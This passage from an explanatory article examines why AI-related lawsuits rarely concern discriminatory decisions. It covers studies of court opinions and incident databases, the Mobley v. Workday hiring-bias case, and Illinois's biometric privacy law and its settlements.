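Individuals sued slightly more often than companies did, but rarely over a decision about them. Of the 150 opinions in their cases, 45% involved consumer protection, 28% data protection and 27% intellectual property. (One opinion can involve several.) Only 22 opinions were mainly about discrimination, bias or civil rights, a category Yu and Hutson call "justice and equity". They include cases brought by rejected job applicants, but also by YouTube creators who said an algorithm had wrongly flagged their videos.

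### How large the gap is

Discrimination makes up a larger share of reported AI harms than of court opinions. Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. In March 2026, 147 of the database's 988 incidents (14.88%) involved discrimination, misrepresentation of a group, or a system that worked worse for some groups than for others. In the study, justice and equity accounted for 4.69% of opinions.

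The paper uses several totals, and that second figure comes from dividing 22 by 469, although the study covers 559 opinions. The 469 seems to result from swapping two digits. The text gives 217 opinions in which AI was only a litigation tool, and changing that number to 127 lowers the total from 559 to 469.

| Opinions counted | Total | Share on justice and equity |
|---|---|---|
| All opinions in the study | 559 | 3.9% |
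| The total in the paper's table | 469 | 4.7% |
| Disputes about AI itself | 342 | 6.4% |
| Disputes about AI itself, without intellectual property | 207 | 10.6% |

The last row is useful because the incident database hardly records intellectual property disputes, with only two incidents in its closest category. The database also has 345 incidents of kinds that courts have no clear category for, such as system failures and disinformation. Excluding those raises discrimination's share to about 23% of incidents. With the unmatched categories removed from both sides, discrimination is still about twice as common among incidents as among opinions. This gap is smaller than the one in the paper's headline figures, and it depends on one person's judgement about which categories match.

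The study has other limits. Its search would miss opinions that used "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of "artificial intelligence". It also doesn't cover state courts, where the Raines are suing OpenAI. One lawsuit can produce several opinions, and a suit that settles early may produce none. For example, the study counted only 23 opinions from investors' suits, although shareholders filed 72 AI-related class actions between 2020 and mid-2026.

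A language model, GPT-5, did most of the sorting. Two researchers checked 50 opinions by hand, and agreement on the topic was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This agreement is good, but 50 opinions would include only about two on justice and equity.

The roles that Yu and Hutson assigned to the parties are a bigger problem than the software. Their "AI subject" is anyone whom an AI system directly affects, a much broader group than the similar-sounding "decision subject". It includes music publishers who are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and even a firefighters' pension fund that sued the software company Oracle as an investor, over Oracle's statements about an AI-powered database. The study's counts of AI subjects therefore cannot show how often people sue over decisions that software made about them.

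### Who the recorded victims are

A second study, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), looked at the victims. It used AIAAIC, an independent database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In March and April 2024, experts read incidents from the database and noted who was harmed and how. Their 816 annotations divide victims into nine groups.

The experts recorded users and "vulnerable groups", such as children, women and minorities, most often. For harm to human rights and civil liberties, they recorded vulnerable groups 40 times and users 39 times. For physical harm, the counts were 22 and 14. They rarely or never recorded investors and "subjects" for almost every type of harm.

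The count for subjects is low partly because of how Vei and colleagues define the groups. "Subjects" are people whom a system targets and who have little control over it, such as patients and delivery drivers, but job and visa applicants who knowingly interact with a system count as users. Ruth, the invented warehouse supervisor in Denver, filled in an online form, so the experts would probably have called her a user. They might have put her in a vulnerable group if they had thought her age or sex important. The "workers" group combines ordinary employees with the contractors who train AI systems. These counts therefore do not show that AI rarely harms decision subjects or data workers.

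The figure for investors is harder to dismiss, although the experts did their work just as the SEC was bringing its first AI washing cases. Investors hardly appear among the recorded victims, yet they have some of the strongest legal protection, so the number of recorded incidents cannot be the reason for it.

Vei and colleagues mainly wanted to decide which harms need attention first. They rank the nine groups and give each type of harm a score between 0 and 1, which rises as more of its victims come from groups near the top. Their illustrative ranking, which others can replace with their own, puts the general public at the top and decision subjects second from the bottom. Political and economic harm scores highest under this ranking, at 0.85. Under a different ranking, the same harm would score 0.13. Small changes to the ranking made little difference, but a regulator who thought decision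 subjects mattered most could get quite different priorities from the same incidents.

### Why unfair decisions rarely make the news

Incident databases depend heavily on journalism. The OECD's incident monitor, which logged the Olivia leak, uses software to pick out incidents and victims from news articles. Vei and colleagues say it can miss less prominent victims, especially when the harm is complicated or little reported.

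Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people. Of these, 1,000 learn that software was involved, 20 of those suspect a mistake, and one of those finds evidence that a journalist could check. The database gains an incident only if that person contacts a newspaper and the newspaper is interested. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online already knows that software was involved and that something is wrong, and she has evidence that a journalist could check.

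The number of incidents is a poor measure of how many people AI harmed, because each reported case counts once, however many people it affects. The Olivia leak, which put millions of applicants' records at risk, is one incident, and a single fake video of a politician may be one too.

Decision subjects do get into the news when the decision is an accusation. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The state demanded repayment and penalties, so these people knew something had happened and had letters to prove it, whereas a job applicant who never gets an interview has no such letter. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. In the Netherlands, thousands of families learned through similar demands that the tax authority had wrongly treated them as childcare benefit cheats.

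### What Derek Mobley had to get past

*Mobley v. Workday* is one of the 22 justice and equity disputes in the federal opinions, and it has faced most of the barriers that keep others out of court. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. Nobody told him that software was responsible, but he inferred it, partly because one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued in February 2023.

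Another applicant got better evidence by applying twice to the tutoring company iTutorGroup. She was turned down when she gave her real date of birth, but got an interview when she gave a later one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, sued the company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, or about $1,800 each. This method works only if the software uses a simple rule and the applicant thinks to test it.

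To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused. This rule can exclude people whom a system has plainly misclassified. Name-matching software at the credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 of them had no standing to claim damages, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone.

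Mobley has got past this barrier for now. According to Mealey's' *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Judge Rita Lin held that an applicant's qualifications might affect damages but not standing. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants need not prove they would have got the job.

Discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday did not employ the applicants or reject them in its own name. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' "agent" (Proskauer, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*). In July 2024 Lin found this plausible because employers had allegedly handed part of the job of rejecting applicants to the software. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. If the agent theory survives, applicants will not have to sue hundreds of employers separately.

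**Arbitration and immunity.** Yu and Hutson found that companies often end a case early by pointing to an arbitration clause. Online platforms can also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects them from liability for what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), families of victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended the group's posts. An appeals court dismissed the case under Section 230 without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm.

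Neither defence has played a large part in Mobley's case. Job applicants do not usually sign a contract with the employer's software supplier, although some employers put arbitration clauses in their own forms. Workday would also struggle to describe a score its own software produced as somebody else's speech.

**Proof of discrimination.** It is very hard to prove that software or its seller intended to discriminate. Yu and Hutson treat this as a major barrier, but they overstate it for employment. People who sue the government for discrimination under the Constitution must prove intent, but federal employment law has long allowed "disparate impact" claims, which argue that a practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whatever anyone intended. Mobley's case now depends on this kind of claim.

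Workday argued that the 1967 age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring such claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still appeal when the case ends, so the applicants could win at trial and lose on this point years later.

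In June 2026, Judge Lin gave them a fallback by allowing claims under California's discrimination law to go ahead, even for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

The applicants have lost federal support. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement. The order doesn't stop individuals from suing, but they have to gather the evidence themselves.

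### Whether thousands of applicants can sue together

The age claim is a collective action, which people must join, whereas a class action normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that there might be "hundreds of millions" of them. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

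Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did. If only ten million people were eligible, about one in 670 joined. Most of the rest may never have seen the notice, or may not have known that their application form ran on Workday's software.

Workday also argued in 2025 that it did not recommend or screen out anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to a tool that rates an applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

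The central question is whether one system treated all these people the same way. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, because thousands of local managers had decided their pay and promotions. But the court added that a biased test that every applicant had to take would be different. In May 2025, Judge Lin thought Workday's software looked more like such a test. She was applying a lenient standard, under which the allegation roughly has to be plausible, and she will examine the evidence more strictly at the next stage.

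In its November 2026 filings, Workday describes employers as more like Walmart's managers, each making their own decisions. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each employer chooses whether and how to use them. Workday opposes the proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, as well as the age collective.

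Members of the collective must show that the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday's strongest argument is that for the great majority "there is no evidence" of this. The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained from Workday did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what had caused the rejections.

This may defeat the applicants, but it doesn't show that the software was fair. An applicant cannot see whether an employer switched on a feature, so the evidence has to come from Workday or its customers. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, nobody could have checked the results for age bias. An expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates on CVs, but that takes time and money.

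Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Those outcomes were rejection or silence, which most applicants get from most employers, so the similarity is weak evidence that the software made no difference. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

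Money and lawyers have also been a problem. In January 2026, a week before their request for class certification was due, the applicants' lawyers asked for six more months and blamed Workday for producing documents late. The judge accused them of unreasonable delay. They answered that the AARP Foundation, linked to AARP, the large American organisation for older people, was in serious talks about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Shareholders rarely have this difficulty, because specialised law firms compete to represent them.

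Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. A court may never decide this if Lin breaks up the collective and refuses to certify the classes.

### How Illinois let a scattered group win

Yu and Hutson conclude that which cases reach court depends more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI does harm. People who have been harmed therefore look for an earlier step where the company broke a clear rule, such as collecting their data without permission. The best example of such a rule is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act.

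Illinois passed the law in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt, leaving it unclear who would get the fingerprints. Companies must tell people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their faces or hands. People whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees. If their actual losses are larger, they can claim that amount instead.

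The law removes several of the barriers that Mobley faces. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass could sue without showing any further harm. People who lack standing in federal court can often sue in state court. Plaintiffs do not have to prove discrimination, intent or financial loss. It is also easier to sue as a class, because the question of whether the company asked for consent is usually the same for everyone.

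Three Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that scanned faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. The class had about 6.9 million members, so at a fixed $1,000 each, Facebook faced damages of $6.9 billion. It settled for $650 million. About 1.6 million people filed a claim, and each got roughly $400. No individual would have hired a lawyer for that sum, so the class was a latent group in Olson's terms. The fixed damages gave the lawyers a reason to act for it, and they received $97.5 million.

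| Company | What people complained about | Settlement | What each person got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Face scans for photo tagging | $650 million (2021) | About $400 |
| Google | Face grouping in Google Photos | $100 million (2022) | About $95 |
| TikTok | Collection of face and other personal data, across the United States | $92 million (2022) | About $165 in Illinois, less than $30 elsewhere |
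| BNSF Railway | Fingerprint scans of truck drivers at rail yards | $75 million (2024) | About $1,600 before legal fees |
| Clearview AI | A face recognition database built from photographs on the web | A 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million (2025) | Depends on what the stake is worth when the class sells it |

The TikTok settlement comes close to a natural experiment. People across the country had used the same app, but Illinois users received shares six times as large as users elsewhere did, mainly because their state's law gave them a stronger claim.

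These cases also help people who are not users. Truck drivers had little choice about giving BNSF their fingerprints if they wanted to enter its yards. Most people in Clearview's database had never used its product and may never have heard of it. Yu and Hutson also mention a suit by online teachers who said a company had used their faces without permission to train a recognition system. Unlike Kenyan moderators, the teachers had a law that sets a fixed sum for a violation that is easy to prove.

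### The 2024 amendment

The sums could also become absurdly large. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone without consent, not just the first time. The case concerned the burger chain White Castle, whose staff used fingerprints to log in to its computers. For example, a worker who scanned a finger four times per shift, for 250 shifts a year over five years, would make 5,000 scans. At $1,000 each, the employer would owe that one worker $5 million. White Castle estimated that its bill could exceed $17 billion.

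The judges said that courts could award less, and suggested that legislators revisit the law. In August 2024 Illinois amended it so that a person can recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from them in the same way. The hypothetical worker's claim falls from $5 million to $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless. The amendment also lets people consent electronically. Judges at first disagreed about whether the new limit applied to lawsuits that had already begun.

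Businesses had pressed for this change, which weakened the claims of people who sue. But it seems a reasonable correction, since a worker who clocks in 5,000 times does not suffer 5,000 separate injuries. Legislators kept the right to sue and the fixed damages, so a class of a million people could still claim $1 billion.

Critics also point out that many of the suits were against ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks rather than technology companies, that lawyers often received far more than any worker, and that some companies kept products out of Illinois. In 2018, for example, people there could not use a Google feature that matched their selfies with faces in famous paintings.

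A determined public official can punish a company at least as hard as a class action can. Texas has a similar law on biometric data, dating from 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and he did not sue Facebook's owner, Meta, until 2022. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over much the same face-tagging feature, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. The money went to the state, not to the Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned.

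The Illinois law is also narrow because it covers only whether a company had permission to collect someone's data, not whether the company treated them fairly afterwards. If an employer gets written consent to scan applicants' faces during video interviews and the software then misjudges them, the applicants have no claim under this law.

Legislators could use the same design for automated decisions. Colorado's 2026 law requires employers to tell applicants about their software but does not let applicants sue. If each of the 1,000 people who applied for Ruth's job could claim $1,000 for a missing notice, the total would be $1 million, enough to interest a law firm. The employer's website would show whether it had posted the notice, so nobody would need data on ages or an expert on causation. But the employer could comply by adding a sentence to its application form, and the software would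 still read Ruth's 13 years of experience as three.
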